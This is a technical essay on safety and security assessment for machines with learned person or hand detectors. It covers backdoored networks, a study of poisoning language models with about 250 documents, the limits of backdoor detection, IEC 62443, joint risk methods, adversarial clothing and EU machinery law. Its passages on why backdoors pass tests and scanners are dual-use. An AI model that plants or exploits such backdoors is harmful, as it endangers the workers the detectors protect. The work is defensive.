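In another test, they retrained a backdoored US network to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean images. They kept the early layers and replaced the last three, a common way to save training time. The new network correctly identified 74.9 per cent of ordinary Swedish signs, compared with 72.7 per cent for one derived from a US network without a backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, while the other reached 70.2 per cent. A user who compared the two on ordinary signs would have chosen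 the one with the backdoor. Hawkins's stop-sign detector also starts from an existing network, the one from an automated truck, so it could inherit a backdoor too.

### Why a backdoored model passes its safety tests

The three-pixel network B, which correctly detected both the standing adult and the wheelchair user, can illustrate the problem. Suppose the image has a fourth pixel, x₄, which is 1 only if a certain mark is visible. An attacker adds a hidden unit h₃ = x₄ and changes the output to

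y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃

If no test image contains the mark, h₃ is always 0, and the altered network gives the same scores as the original. When an adult stands next to the mark, y is 1 − 2 = −1, and the program reports that no person is present.

A tester who measured neuron coverage would notice that h₃ never becomes active. Gu and colleagues suggested looking for such idle parts, and their sign detectors did contain groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. However, a backdoor does not need its own unit. If the attacker instead subtracts x₄ inside h₁, the network still misses the adult next to the mark, but every unit has a normal purpose.

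Statistical tests have the same limitation. The attacker decides how often the trigger appears after approval, but during testing it appears only by accident. Suppose that happens in one image in a million. The 26,393 test images that Pai requires then have about a 2.6 per cent chance of containing the trigger. Even if they did, it would add only one miss to the roughly 2,600 that Pai allows, which is a tenth of the images.

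### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In their digit experiment, Gu and colleagues reported success when only 10 per cent of the training images were poisoned. Large datasets would offer some protection if an attacker always needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

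The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned text made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

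The study does not establish how many poisoned images an attack on a camera system would need. If that number is similarly constant as datasets grow, random checks become less useful. Suppose 250 of 52,000 images are poisoned, and staff check 500 at random. They have a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned image, though they may take it for an ordinary labelling mistake. If 250 of 5.2 million images are poisoned, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

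Checking labels also does not protect against every kind of poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*), so a reviewer would have to notice the alteration itself.

### How well detection works

In 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA started TrojAI, a programme in which teams competed to find planted backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two approaches that emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has other models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would activate a backdoor.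 It was arguably the most successful approach, but it takes far more computation.

Both can raise an alarm when nobody has attacked the model. For example, a network that has learned to associate cows with grass has a shortcut that somebody could exploit like a planted trigger. A safety engineer would want to know about either, but only a planted trigger is a reason to investigate the supplier. Reese and colleagues also report that removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance remains unsolved. After an attempted repair, defenders cannot be certain the model is clean.

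Published success rates for defences should be read with caution. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that more than 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. Only about 58 per cent of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. In their own experiments on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images, only Metasift both suppressed the backdoors and preserved accuracy. Metasift works on the training data before training begins, so a manufacturer that buys a finished network cannot use it.

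These experiments used classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that object detectors are harder to protect because a backdoor can make one object disappear, add another or change its class. One kind of defence designed for detectors, described in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), makes small changes to each image during operation. The boxes or scores normally change too, but detections caused by a trigger often stay the same. This check seems less suited to a backdoor that makes a person disappear, because the detector also keeps finding no one in an image that really is empty.

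A manufacturer should give limited weight to a clean scan. A scanner that finds 90 per cent of the backdoors in a test collection does not reduce the risk by 90 per cent, because an attacker can run the same scanner before delivering the model.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

If inspecting the finished network provides only weak evidence, the manufacturer has to control how the network is developed. IEC 62443 offers a structure for this, with separate parts for plant operators, system builders and component suppliers.

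A central idea is to divide a system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, connected by conduits. On the metal press whose neural network detects hands, the camera, its computer and the stop circuit could form one zone, and the production planning system another. The conduit between them might let only production figures out and only signed updates in. The plant attacked with Triton had separated its safety network poorly.

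Each zone gets a target security level (SL), which describes the attacker the zone should withstand. The last column gives examples for a training pipeline.

| Level | Attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident | An employee copies unchecked images into the training folder |
| SL 2 | Someone acting deliberately, with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | A labeller with a grudge uses a colleague's password |
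| SL 3 | Someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of automation systems | A criminal group breaks into the training server and replaces the parameters |
| SL 4 | As SL 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation | A state agency infiltrates the supplier of a pretrained network |

A team can set a different target for each of seven groups of requirements, including user authentication, system integrity and availability. Security level (SL) 3 and safety integrity level (SIL) 3 measure different things, despite their similar abbreviations.

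Part 4-1 of the series covers how a supplier develops a product. Its eight practices are managing the process, specifying security requirements, design, coding, testing, handling reported flaws, issuing updates and writing instructions for users. These practices require the supplier to protect the development environment and the private keys used for signing, and to assess components from other suppliers. Part 4-2 covers what the product must do, such as identify users, limit what each may change, check the integrity of its software and record events. The requirements increase with the security level. Security measures must not interfere with essential functions. For example, a press must still stop when a hand is in danger, even if a user's password has expired.

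Belliardi lists second editions of both parts as work in progress. He thinks security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than the corresponding safety standards, and further behind.

### From the first image to the press

The zones in a factory protect the press after delivery, but the neural network's behaviour depends on what happened earlier, at the manufacturer and its suppliers. The manufacturer can treat each of those earlier stages as its own zone.

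| Stage | Controls that carry over | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Authenticated cameras and uploads; a record of where each image came from | Whether somebody staged the scene |
| Labelling | Personal accounts, logs, a second person's approval | Poisoned images with correct labels |
| Training on outside servers | Contract requirements, restricted access, fixed software versions, signed results | Whether the parameters really came from the agreed data and program |
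| Using a pretrained network | Trusted source, digital signature, recorded version | What the publisher or its suppliers trained into it |
| Running on the press | Signed updates, an integrity check at start-up, restricted access | A trigger that enters through the camera |

Signing is one control that carries over to machine learning, but it protects a network only after release. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined a popular repository of pretrained networks and found 22 linked entries without a hash. For another model, the published hash did not match the download, and none of the 24 comments mentioned it. An attacker who can edit the download page can also replace the hash, so Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which require the publisher's private key. A signature proves only who released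 the file and that nobody changed it afterwards, so a network poisoned during training still gets a valid signature.

Provenance records are most useful after an incident. If the manufacturer learns that somebody misused a labeller's account, it can find every image labelled from that account and every network trained on those images. Without the records, it would have to suspect all its networks. The test images should be in a separate zone from the training images, with different access rights, because somebody who can alter both sets can hide the damage.

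Controls at one stage do not make up for a gap at another. Huang and colleagues calculated how stronger controls would affect the feasibility of known attack techniques in five open-source AI projects. In KServe, software for running models on servers, giving a selected group of controls the top score raised the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band from two to nine. The worst-case risk did not change, because other techniques depended on controls outside that group. These results come from a scoring method and have not been tested by attacking the projects.

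ISO/IEC 27001 applies to the organisations along the path. It sets requirements for an information security management system, in which an organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and regularly checks that they work. Its list of possible controls covers access rights, supplier relationships and change management, among others. A labelling company or cloud provider can obtain a certificate, but the certificate covers only the management system within a stated scope, not a particular dataset or network. The press manufacturer should therefore check that the scope includes the labelling or training service it buys.

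### The advice in Clause 10.3.5

Clause 10.3.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with poisoning. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers should keep data, including its provenance, access rights and quality measures, under configuration control throughout the model's life. The clause recommends a process like the one in Annex C of ISO 26262-6, which covers configuration and calibration data. This is a sensible process to follow because such data, like a network's parameters, can change what software does without any change to the code.

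In the same clause, ISO and the IEC also warn about training on outside servers. Encrypting the data and disguising its labels help protect it from theft, but an attacker may design poisoned data to pass the customer's own tests, for example by using neurons that normal data do not activate. ISO and the IEC suggest removing neurons that hardly respond to clean inputs (pruning), then lightly retraining the model on data the developer has protected locally.

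Pruning and then retraining a network can reduce the risk, but the BadNets experiment and the TrojAI results show why it cannot prove that the network has no backdoor. The Swedish network in the BadNets experiment kept its backdoor through retraining, although Gu and colleagues had not pruned it first. Pruning also changes the network, so the developer has to check that it still detects hands as well as before.

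Two ordinary security activities have no ready equivalent for a learned component. The first is code review. A reviewer can look for a secret password in a program, but a list of ten million weights contains no readable instruction such as "ignore hands next to a yellow mark". Weight analysis is a statistical substitute with the weaknesses already described. The second is showing that a backdoor is absent. Nobody can test every possible trigger, and a formal proof is impossible without a complete specification.

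A manufacturer that cannot accept this uncertainty can train the network from random starting values on its own servers with its own data. This removes two outside suppliers, at considerable cost, but leaves the risk from insiders and staged scenes. The manufacturer can also keep a conventional safety function that does not depend on the network.

### When a security correction means retraining

Security specialists want to correct a known weakness before attackers exploit it, but safety assessors have approved a particular version. The two can often agree on a small patch to conventional software and a test of the parts it affects, but Belliardi notes that correcting a learned component may require retraining.

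Many security fixes leave the network's parameters unchanged. For example, a programmer can fix a buffer overflow in the press's image decoder without changing them. The team can then run 30,000 stored images through the old and new versions and check that the network's outputs are identical, which takes about 17 minutes at 30 images a second. Delivering the parameters and the rest of the software separately, each with its own signature, makes it easier to show that a patch did not change the parameters.

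With poisoned training data, by contrast, the weakness is in the network's parameters. Suppose the team removes the suspect images and retrains the network. Of the 30,000 test images, all of which show hands, the old version missed 10 and the new one misses 8. If only two of the misses are the same, the new version misses six hands that the old one detected. All six might show dark gloves, which some customers' operators wear every day. The team therefore has to compare the versions image by image as well as in total.

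The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls for regression validation when developers work in repeated learning cycles. They repeat earlier tests to check whether anything that worked before has stopped working. Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 similarly requires the supplier to verify that a security update corrects the flaw without introducing new problems. Neither series specifies how many newly missed hands would be acceptable in exchange for removing a backdoor.

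Settling such questions before an incident saves time. TR 5469 recommends planning for changes in advance, and the plan can take the form of a "model change protocol". It lists the events that may lead to a change, such as a detected anomaly or new demands on the system, and the actions that follow. The extent of the new validation depends on the impact of the change. For the press, the protocol could specify the test images, the limits for new misses, the people who must approve the result and the earlier version to restore if the new one fails.

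Some regulators accept this kind of planning. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device that uses AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will develop and validate them, and their possible effects. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Retraining that goes beyond the plan may need a new review, so a manufacturer that wants to make security corrections this way has to foresee them.

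Retraining and validation may still take weeks, and the press needs protection in the meantime. IEC 62443 allows compensating measures where an operator cannot install a correction at once. Isolating the affected equipment from the network is a common measure, but it does not stop somebody from holding a trigger in front of the camera. A conventional light curtain would be a suitable temporary measure, as would stopping production if the curtain made the work impossible. Restoring an earlier neural network helps only if the provenance records show that its training data did not include the suspect images.

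Once the team knows the trigger, it can add images of hands next to the yellow mark to the permanent test set, and every later version has to detect those hands. If the team knows only that somebody had access to the data, it can't add such images, and the new network may pass the same tests that the poisoned one passed.

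## A joint risk assessment for a robot with a learned person detector

Tests cannot show that a neural network has no backdoor, so a manufacturer also has to assess how one could harm people. Safety engineers can work out the consequences, and security engineers can judge how somebody might plant the backdoor. A joint risk assessment combines their findings with the risks from worn-out parts and from the network failing to detect people when nobody has attacked it.

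### How the standards divide the work

The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, which BSI published for comment, requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis for every relevant phase of the system's life. It does not cover the precautions that keep unauthorised people from interfering with a safety function, and refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 series for those. The 2010 edition similarly recommends analysing reasonably foreseeable security threats and points to IEC 62443 for guidance, according to *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* (Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, 2018).

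The draft adds that protective measures are essential if a cybersecurity assessment has identified a reasonably foreseeable risk. Identifying such a risk depends on someone carrying out the assessment and knowing what could endanger people. A network specialist reviewing a robot might rate its camera as unimportant because the images contain no secrets.

IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), or IEC TR 63069, gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Work under IEC 61508 forms the safety domain, and work under IEC 62443 forms the security domain. A "security environment" is an area where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. Inside such an area, safety engineers can assume that nobody has tampered with the equipment, so they can calculate with failure rates. IEC TR 63069 treats the safety and security risk assessments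 as parts of a higher-level assessment and has a clause on trade-offs between them.

The IEC plans to replace IEC TR 63069 with a technical specification, IEC TS 63069. It will specify requirements as well as recommendations for applying both series to an industrial control system, according to DIN's entry for the German version, *Framework for safety and security*. Belliardi (2026), in *Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, calls this work "a challenge by itself". An earlier IEC document, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), was meant to coordinate safety and security at typical stages of a project, but the IEC withdrew it in January 2025.

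*Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for a machine's safety-related control system. Its countermeasures against corruption include multi-factor authentication, a suitable network architecture, and controls on portable devices, wireless connections and remote access. It does not cover deliberate changes to the hardware, such as rewiring or bypassing a sensor. Some machinery standards, such as ISO 14119, contain measures against foreseeable manipulation of that kind.

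None of these documents covers a jacket with a pattern that hides its wearer from a camera. The pattern works without access to the network or the control system, so a manufacturer could protect every route into the controller and still not consider what people might wear in front of the camera.

The projects that Belliardi listed in May 2026 support his personal opinion that security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing lag behind safety standards. Three parts of ISO/IEC 22440 deal with AI and functional safety, while none of the IEC 62443 projects on the list has AI in its title. Belliardi considers this urgent because functional safety needs security to protect it.

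### A robot with two sensors

This example and its figures are invented. An unfenced robot arm works in a hall, and people enter its working area four times an hour on average. A camera with a learned person detector and a conventional laser scanner both monitor the area, and either can stop the robot. The camera misses one entry in 1,000 and the scanner one in 10,000. The manufacturer's target is fewer than 10⁻⁶ undetected entries per hour, or fewer than one in 114 years for a single robot.

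The rate of undetected entries is

R = n · c · q

where n is the number of entries per hour, c is the probability that the camera misses a person, and q is the probability that the scanner also misses a person whom the camera has missed. If the misses are independent, q is simply the scanner's miss rate of 10⁻⁴. R is then 4 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the target.

If the scanner also misses 5 per cent of the people the camera misses, q is 0.05 and R is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 200 times the limit. With the robot running day and night, somebody would enter undetected about once every seven months.

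Separate tests of the two sensors would not reveal the difference. In 100,000 entries, the camera misses 100 people and the scanner misses 10. Even if both sensors miss 5 of the same people, each still has the miss rate its manufacturer promised.

To meet the target, q must be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the scanner must miss fewer than one in 4,000 of the people the camera misses. Showing this in normal operation with 95 per cent confidence would take about 12 million entries without a joint miss, or more than 340 years for one robot. The team can save time by collecting situations in which the camera fails and testing the scanner only on them. This takes about 12,000 trials without a miss, but the situations must be representative of the camera's failures.

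In this hall, a common-cause failure might come from a pillar that hides part of the area from both sensors, or from a forklift that bends the bracket holding them. Both sensors might also depend on the same power supply, or on the same relay to stop the robot.

Diversity helps only if a cause of failure affects the two channels differently. ISO and the IEC list N-version programming as one form of redundancy, in which developers train several models independently so that they are unlikely to make the same errors. A second network with its own camera could correct some of the first network's mistakes, but both would still need light. The laser scanner provides its own light, so it complements the camera better in a dark hall, but the pillar blocks both sensors.

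### What the joint methods add

Zhao names STPA-Sec and FMVEA among the methods for analysing safety and security together. A third, the attack-fault tree, combines the fault trees of safety engineering with the attack trees of security. Each can reveal something about the robot that the calculation above leaves out.

STPA-Sec extends STPA's search for unsafe control actions to include those caused deliberately. Analysts draw a diagram showing who or what controls the robot and what information each decision depends on. For each command, such as "stop", they ask when it would be dangerous if missing, wrong, late or too short.

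Suppose that pallets enter the robot's area on a conveyor. So that pallets don't stop the robot, the controller ignores both sensors while two photocells detect a pallet, which is called muting. A person who walks in beside the pallet has no protection, even though the camera, scanner and controller all work as designed. An attacker could create the same situation by placing a box in front of the photocells. If one entry in 10,000 happens during muting, there are 4 × 10⁻⁴ unprotected entries per hour, a thousand times the rate calculated from independent misses. The rest of the example assumes that the designers have removed the muting and that pallets arrive through a tunnel too small for a person.

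FMVEA, short for failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis, adds attacks to an FMEA. For each component, analysts list how it can fail and how somebody could misuse it, which weakness would make that possible, and what the effect would be. Two rows for the robot's camera could look like this:

| What goes wrong | Cause | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps receiving the same image | A fault in the camera | A counter in each image, which the controller checks |
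| The controller receives old images of an empty area | An attacker on the network replays a recording | A counter protected by an authentication code |

In both cases, the controller registers an empty area while somebody is standing in it. A safety engineer who considered only the fault might choose the plain counter, which an attacker can forge. The code in the second row deals with both causes. Analysts who examine components one at a time can easily overlook dangerous combinations.

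An attack-fault tree shows how faults and attack steps can combine to cause an unwanted event, in this case the failure of both sensors to detect a person. The event is at the top of the tree, and its possible causes are below it. Analysts join causes with AND if all of them are necessary and with OR if one is enough. For independent faults, they multiply the probabilities at an AND. For attacks, they can use effort instead, adding it at an AND and taking the smallest value at an OR.

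Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to tamper with the detector and 10 days to change the scanner's settings, so defeating both sensors takes 30 days. If one maintenance password gives access to both, and the attacker can obtain it in 5 days, the whole attack takes only 5 days. The shared password weakens the security argument just as a shared cause of misses weakens the safety argument.

### A comparison in a mine

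Hänninen and colleagues tested whether a joint analysis finds more hazards than an ordinary one. They studied a planned transport system for an underground mine, in which operators above ground can drive some of the vehicles remotely. Remote driving allows work to resume after blasting, while dust and gases still make the mine too dangerous for people.

The researchers first did a preliminary hazard analysis under IEC 62061, the machinery standard based on IEC 61508. They then widened the definition of the system to include people who might interfere with it, such as staff, subcontractors and criminals, and all the interfaces those people could use. When they repeated the analysis with deliberate and accidental misuse included, they found new hazards and new ways for the system to become dangerous. The researchers say they would not have found these with the original analysis because the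 root causes did not count as failures.

This is good evidence that the scope of an analysis matters but weak evidence of how much, because Hänninen and colleagues neither list nor count the new hazards, and a second look at the same system might have revealed some of them anyway. They compare two scopes, not two methods, so their results give no reason to prefer STPA-Sec to FMVEA or attack-fault trees. More generally, Zhao cites a recent review which found that research has concentrated on how security affects safety and still lacks models that explicitly address the relationship between them.

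### Khlaaf's argument about borrowed methods

Several of these methods come from hardware safety or conventional security. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers have borrowed such methods without accounting for their limits.

FMEA and fault trees suit components with known functions and measured rates of random failure. Software failures are systematic, and a learned model's failures often arise from its normal behavior. FMEA also focuses on defects in individual components, so it does not cover dangers that emerge from the system as a whole, such as muting.

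Khlaaf objects that threat-scoring schemes such as DREAD and CVSS produce subjective scores and rate individual vulnerabilities instead of the design. They also don't cover harm that the system itself could cause, such as a robot with a perfectly protected network hitting a person its camera missed.

According to Khlaaf, the software methods of IEC 61508 do not fill the gap, because a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The methods remain useful for the conventional software around the model. In one case Khlaaf cites, an invalid number in such software led to uncontrolled acceleration.

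Khlaaf proposes a hazard analysis of the whole system that includes security threats as one kind of hazard and is based on the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. The analysis applies only to a stated operational design domain. For the robot, this would include the lighting in the hall, the layout of the area, the people who may enter and the clothes they wear. An analyst who has to describe the clothes is more likely to think of the patterned jacket.

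The argument against failure rates is strongest for the general-purpose models that Khlaaf mainly has in mind, because nobody can list all their uses. A frozen detector with one task in one hall is easier to assess. A team can measure how often it misses people and enter that rate in a fault tree, but the rate holds only for conditions like those of the test. Khlaaf's proposal leaves the likelihood of a hazard to future research.

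### Glare

Glare can make the two sensors fail together even though they work differently and neither has a fault. Suppose low sun shines through a window during 2 per cent of entries. In glare, the camera misses 4 per cent of people and the scanner 0.3 per cent. In ordinary light, the camera misses about 2 in 10,000 and the scanner about 4 in 100,000. Their average miss rates are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴.

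Even if the misses are independent within each kind of light, the probability of a joint miss is

0.02 × 0.04 × 0.003 + 0.98 × 0.0002 × 0.00004 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁶

per entry. At four entries an hour, this is about 10⁻⁵ undetected entries per hour, ten times the limit. Almost all of them happen in glare. Multiplying the two average miss rates hides this, because the average for each sensor includes many hours in which the other sensor works well.

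The team can quantify this performance insufficiency by measuring how often glare occurs and how the sensors behave in it. The manufacturer could add a light sensor that stops the robot in glare. If this sensor recognises 99 per cent of the glare, the remaining 1 per cent contributes about 10⁻⁷ undetected entries per hour, and ordinary light contributes another 3 × 10⁻⁸.

### An altered garment

Suppose somebody prints a jacket with a pattern that makes the detector overlook the wearer. The scanner still works, so the wearer's chance of entering undetected is one in 10,000. It would be one in 10 million if the two sensors failed independently.

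If one entry in 400 involved such a jacket, those entries would use up the whole limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the pattern occurred by chance, for example on a popular shirt, the team could estimate this frequency by looking at what people in the hall wear. If people wear the jacket on purpose, the frequency depends on their motives and on whether they know about the pattern.

A worker annoyed by unnecessary stops might have a motive, just as some workers tape over the switch on a guard. The exemption in ISO/IEC TR 5469 for attackers who could harm only themselves would be a poor argument here, because a colleague might borrow the jacket without knowing what it does.

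The assessment therefore needs a security requirement for the jacket. The manufacturer could require that no published pattern, when printed on ordinary workwear, hides a person from the camera for the whole approach. Testers who know how the detector works would try to defeat it. The employer could also issue the workwear and keep other jackets out of the area. The one-in-10,000 probability is still useful, because it shows how much protection remains if these measures fail.

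### A tampered model

An attacker who gains access to the update server could replace the detector's parameters so that it always reports an empty area. The scanner would then be the only protection, and R would rise to 4 × 10⁻⁴ undetected entries per hour, 400 times the limit.

The controller could detect the tampering by comparing the two sensors. Normally, about once in 250 hours, the scanner detects a person whom the camera has missed. With the tampered detector, this happens about four times an hour, so an alarm after two such events in an hour would soon reveal the problem. The comparison works in this hall because only people should enter the area. Elsewhere, the scanner would also react to objects that the camera correctly ignores. The comparison would also not reveal a backdoor that hides only people with a rare trigger.

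If the attacker can also change the scanner's settings, neither sensor provides any protection, and all four entries per hour are dangerous. Different sensing technologies do not protect against an attacker who has the password for both sensors, so the manufacturer can rely on the scanner after an attack on the camera only if the two have separate accounts, networks and signing keys.

### Which entries take a number

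The scanner might also develop a dangerous random hardware fault, at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a daily test, the fault goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. During that time only the camera is detecting people, and it misses 4 × 10⁻³ entries per hour, so the fault contributes 10⁻⁶ × 12 × 4 × 10⁻³, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸ undetected entries per hour. With a monthly test, the contribution would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, above the limit.

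The relay that stops the robot might fail dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The controller can check at every entry whether the relay has opened. With this check, a relay failure leaves one entry unprotected before the controller reports the failure and a second, slower device cuts the power.

| Cause | Main measure | Entry in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in ordinary light | Two different sensors | 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
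| Misses in glare | Stopping the robot in glare | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Faulty scanner | Daily test | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Faulty relay | Check at every entry | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Altered garment | Tests by people trying to defeat the detector, control of workwear | Security requirement; if it fails, the wearer has a 10⁻⁴ chance of entering undetected |
| Tampered detector | Signed updates, comparison of the sensors | Security requirement; if it fails, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour until somebody notices |
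| Tampering with both sensors | Separate accounts, networks and keys | Security requirement; if it fails, no protection |

The first four entries add up to about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is below the limit. A full assessment would also have to include faults in the camera and its computer, and shared causes such as the bent bracket.

If the manufacturer also gave the attacks a rate, for consistency, whether the robot meets the target would depend on a guess. Suppose the manufacturer guesses that somebody will tamper with a robot's detector once in 100 years and that staff will take 1,000 hours to notice. Each attack then leads to 0.4 undetected entries on average, which adds about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total of about 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ still meets the target. If the guess is once in 10 years, the attacks alone contribute 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the robot misses the target.

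No test of the robot can show which guess is better. An average would also be misleading, because an attacker who controls the update server can tamper with every robot of this model on the same day. The security requirements need other evidence, such as a feasibility rating and break-in attempts by independent testers. A low total in the upper part of the table does not compensate for insufficient security evidence.

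### When safety and security conflict

Measures that protect people from faults can make a system easier to attack, and security measures can themselves endanger people. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes this conflict but leaves it to "a higher level of system suitability considerations" without explaining how to resolve it. The trade-off analysis in IEC TR 63069 belongs at that level.

Somebody outside the window could use a strong lamp to trigger the rule that stops the robot in glare. If restarting takes five minutes, twelve flashes an hour are enough to halt production. The owner loses the use of the machine, but a safety engineer may see no problem because a stationary robot can't hit anybody. Belliardi ranks availability first among the security properties and considers it difficult to assess when AI is involved.

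Such an attack can also become a safety problem. After a week of unexplained stops, the staff might switch off the rule to make their deliveries on time, and the rate of undetected entries in glare would return to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A blind on the window would be better, because it keeps out both the sun and the lamp. If no such measure is available, the robot could slow down instead of stopping, provided it is harmless at the lower speed.

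An input filter that rejects suspicious images presents the manufacturer with a similar choice. If the controller treats a rejected image as empty, it may ignore a person in an unusual jacket. If it treats the image as showing a person, anybody can stop the robot by holding up a strange pattern. Stopping is the safer choice for this robot.

Some conflicts between security and safety are a matter of degree. If checking an authentication code delays each camera message by 50 milliseconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 8 centimetres closer to the robot in that time, and the designers can enlarge the monitored area to compensate. Training the detector to recognise people in clothing altered to fool it may make it miss more people in ordinary clothes. Assuming misses are independent, the robot would still meet its target if the camera's miss rate doubled to 2 × 10⁻³, but not if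 it tripled.

Safety mechanisms can also give attackers new ways in. Zhao's examples are remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and remote software updates. A technician may need to move the arm with the sensors switched off to free somebody who is trapped, but an attacker could exploit the same function. A key switch on the robot that permits only slow movement would let the technician do this without making the function available to an attacker on the network.

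### One merged assessment or two coordinated ones

The question behind IEC TR 63069 was whether to manage safety and security separately, in cooperation, or as one integrated system. Hänninen and colleagues favour adding security threats to the existing safety process, with one list of hazards and one scale of risk. They assigned IEC 62061 safety integrity levels to every hazard in the mine, including those related to security.

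A merged assessment can show which hazards share a cause. A small manufacturer could put the same few people in charge of the robot's sensors, network and updates. They would see that one password gives access to both sensors, and that a lamp can trigger the rule against glare. The team would weigh all the hazards against one another within a single budget, and could follow a standard that certification bodies already accept. Hänninen and colleagues also recommend recording whether each hazard comes from safety or security, so that the team can choose remedies from the appropriate standards.

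The weak point is the common scale for safety and security. Classifying a hazard under IEC 62061 requires estimating its probability, which for an attack is largely a guess. The resulting safety integrity level (SIL) also does not indicate which attacker a protective function should withstand. Hänninen and colleagues recognise that somebody has to translate the required rigour between safety and security, but they do not provide a translation.

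The alternative is to keep two assessments and coordinate them. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams work largely independently and exchange information at agreed points. Johnson and Kelly argue that merging is difficult because the disciplines differ in processes, information, language and professional outlook. Zhao also cites guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority that a safety argument is incomplete if it leaves out security.

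This arrangement works best for a large manufacturer with specialists in both fields. The security team can review new threats every week, while the safety team keeps its approved calculation until something affects one of its assumptions. Each team uses evidence that suits its subject, and nobody has to turn a feasibility rating into a failure rate. However, neither team may deal with the patterned jacket if security specialists consider it an image recognition problem and safety specialists consider it an attack.

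For the robot, two coordinated assessments seem preferable, provided that both teams work from one list of dangerous events. The safety team would tell the security team which signals, settings and parameters could cause each event if somebody changed them. The security team would tell the safety team which attacks remain possible and which assumptions about independence no longer hold. Both teams would have to approve any measure that can stop the robot or switch off a sensor. A small company could achieve much the same with one merged assessment if it kept failure rates and security requirements in separate columns.

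The teams also need to agree on which events would require them to reopen the assessment. IEC TS 63074 has an annex on such triggers for security. One trigger for the robot would be the publication of a pattern that hides people from this type of detector. If anybody who enters might be wearing it, the safety team can no longer rely on the camera. The scanner alone would have to miss fewer than one person in four million to meet the target, but it misses one in 10,000. The owner would have to put up a fence or slow the robot down until the manufacturer had a detector that withstands the pattern.

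## European law on machinery with learned safety functions

Most of the standards discussed so far are voluntary, but a manufacturer that sells machines in the European Union (EU) must also comply with EU law. Three EU laws matter for the metal press whose camera and neural network stop it when they detect a hand. The Machinery Regulation covers the safety of the machine, the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that can connect to other devices or networks. In this example, the manufacturer built the detector itself, froze the network's parameters before delivery and sends updates over the internet.

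### Corruption and control systems

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its Annex III contains essential health and safety requirements, two of which deal with attackers. The requirements set out what a machine must achieve, and the manufacturer chooses the technical means.

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires that connecting another device to the press must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The press must also show which safety-relevant software it is running, and collect evidence when somebody changes the software or its configuration. The network's parameters should count as critical data,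 since a change to them can make the network miss a hand. Signed updates, an integrity check and a log of installed versions would cover much of this section.

A glove whose pattern hides the hand from the network does not alter the software, data or hardware, so Section 1.1.9 hardly applies. Section 1.2.1 is broader and requires control systems, where appropriate to the risks, to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". If somebody has published a pattern that works on the press, the manufacturer could hardly call such an attempt unforeseeable. An operator who wears the glove to avoid unnecessary stops may not be a third party, but manufacturers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

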